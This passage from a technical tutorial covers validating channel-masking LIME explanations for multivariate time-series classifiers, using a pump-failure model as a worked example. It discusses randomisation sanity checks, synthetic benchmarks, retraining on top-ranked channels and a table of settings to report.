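for Banzhaf values such as the pump's channel weights. Here w and w′ are the two models' lists of weights. No single weight can change by more than 2δ. This is useful if someone compresses a model after explaining it. If the compressed version's outputs stay within 0.01 of the original's on every altered window, no weight moves by more than 0.02. In their experiments, methods that remove features also passed the randomisation test, while some gradient-based methods changed more slowly.

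The test is still worth running because it catches programming errors, such as reading saved predictions or loading the wrong model file. It can also show which weights come from the fill. The engineer gives the pump network random parameters 20 times and explains each version with the original uniform noise. Flow ranks first by absolute weight in 17 of the 20, and vibration in one. The random networks haven't been trained on pump data, so flow must rank first because its fill changes the input so much.

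The signs are less consistent, with flow's weight positive in nine of those 17 networks and negative in eight. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* compared absolute values, but *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) describes a gradient method that fails the randomization check on absolute values and passes when the signs are kept. It also cites evidence that results depend on the task. It makes sense to compare signed and absolute weights separately. Because a random network's output may hardly vary, it also makes sense to compare the weights' proportions instead of their sizes.

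Passing proves little. An explanation can respond to the model's parameters and still be wrong about which channels matter.

### Artificial series with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct weights for real data, so the quickest check is to run the program on a linear function of the channel means. Each channel's correct weight is then its slope times the difference between its observed mean and its midrange. If the program doesn't reproduce these weights within its standard error, it has a bug.

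Testing the method on a trained network takes more work. The user needs artificial data in which only some channels determine the class, and a network of the same type trained on that data. The Python package *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) creates such data by adding a pattern to a background signal, and records where the pattern is. Its tutorial *Multivariate Time Series* shows how to restrict a pattern to chosen channels and get a separate record for each. Patterns can be placed at random positions so that a network can't classify by position alone, a precaution Baer and colleagues also took in their own experiments.

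The data should force the network to use every informative channel. In the tutorial, each of the three channels contains something that distinguishes the classes, so a network could do well using only one. Weights of zero for the other two would then be correct, but the test would count them as mistakes. Serramazza and colleagues used a better design, in which two randomly chosen channels contain a short burst of higher frequency and the class depends on whether the two frequencies add up to more than a threshold. The other original channels may contain a square wave as a decoy.

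The task also shouldn't be too simple. Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, 2023) tested three datasets generated with the popular benchmark of Ismail and colleagues. A ridge classifier that ignores the order of the time steps classified all three perfectly, and its coefficients located the informative block almost without error. The researchers advise against using this benchmark for time series. It can still catch bugs, but success on it is weak evidence that an explanation method will work on networks that respond to shapes or delays.

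*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) describes a test for explanations of forecasting models, using four channels and 96 time steps. In each window, every channel has an even chance of driving the forecast. The correct answer changes from window to window, so an explanation can't score well by always naming the same channels. Scoring doesn't require replacement values for masked channels, although LIME still needs them to produce its weights.

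For the pump, the engineer generates six channels with the same ranges as the real ones, including the faulty flow reading, and makes the class depend on vibration and pressure together. Flow is among the top two channels in 61 of 200 test windows when the masking noise is drawn from the full range, and in four when it is drawn from the 1st to 99th percentiles. Both results come from a new network, so they test the procedure but can't prove that the explanation of the original network is right. If the procedure fails on the artificial data, the engineer should fix it before returning to the real data.

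### Retraining on the top-ranked channels

The check that takes the most computation is to train new models on only the channels that the explanation ranks highest. Serramazza and colleagues did this with the full Military Press data, which has 50 channels for the positions of 25 body parts. They explained ConvTran with SHAP and with feature ablation, using ten segments per channel, and averaged the results over time and over all the series. Both methods picked the same eight channels. They then trained each classifier five times and reported its best accuracy.

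| Channels used | dResNet | ResNet | ConvTran | MiniRocket | Rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight from the explanations | 0.771 | 0.746 | 0.828 | 0.810 | 0.855 |
| Eight from experts | 0.781 | 0.771 | 0.844 | 0.769 | 0.831 |
| 14 from a selection algorithm | 0.573 | 0.650 | 0.808 | 0.791 | 0.836 |
| All 50 | 0.504 | 0.615 | 0.831 | 0.805 | 0.823 |

The method was useful in practice, since ranking the channels took about a minute and discarding 42 of them made no classifier noticeably worse. But retraining tests the data more than the model, because each new model can use the remaining channels differently. The eight channels were chosen from explanations of ConvTran, yet ConvTran did not improve, while dResNet gained 27 percentage points.

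The eight channels selected using the explanations and the eight selected by experts had only three in common, yet retraining on either set led to similar accuracy. Good accuracy after retraining therefore can't show which channels the original model used. The comparison also didn't include eight randomly chosen channels, so it can't show how much of the gain came from having fewer channels.

The pump shows the same problem in reverse. A network trained on all six channels is right 92% of the time, and one trained without vibration is right 91%, because motor current carries much of the same information. The engineer could remove the vibration sensor and retrain, but the original network still depends on vibration, and replacing that channel lowers its score by 0.34.

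If accuracy falls sharply after retraining on the top channels, the ranking has probably missed something the task needs, or the original model needed many channels at once. The next step is to add channels back in order of weight. If accuracy stays high, the top channels are sufficient for the task, but the other checks are still needed to establish whether the original model used them.

### What to report

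Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution is meaningful only relative to its assumptions, so a study should publish both. To reproduce the weights from channel-masking LIME, another person needs the settings below. The middle column contains the engineer's corrected report.

| Setting | Pump report | Also needed in other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model and output | Network version 3.1, probability of failure within a day | Class explained, log-odds or probability, whether the model is random |
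| Window | Pump 14, 200 steps ending at noon on 3 May, channels standardised over the training data | How the windows were chosen, if there are several |
| Unit | Six whole channels | Members of each group, or segment boundaries |
| Fill | Uniform noise, a new draw at each step, 1st to 99th percentile of the training data | Source of donor channels, and whether masked channels share a donor |
| Masks | All 64, with 15 fills each, original included | Probability of keeping a channel, or how the number to replace is drawn |
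| Runs | Ten, with seeds 1 to 10 | Number of samples per run |
| Sample weights | Equal | Distance, whether it compares masks or windows, full kernel formula and width |
| Surrogate | Linear regression on the mask averages, with an intercept and no penalty | Penalty strength, whether the errors are summed or averaged, any channel selection |
| Weights | Signed averages over the ten runs, with standard errors | How weights from different windows were combined |
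| Checks | R², error on the original window, noise floor, ablations, weights with a second fill | Effective sample size, number of clipped or dropped predictions |
| Software | Code and library versions | Any default settings that changed between versions |
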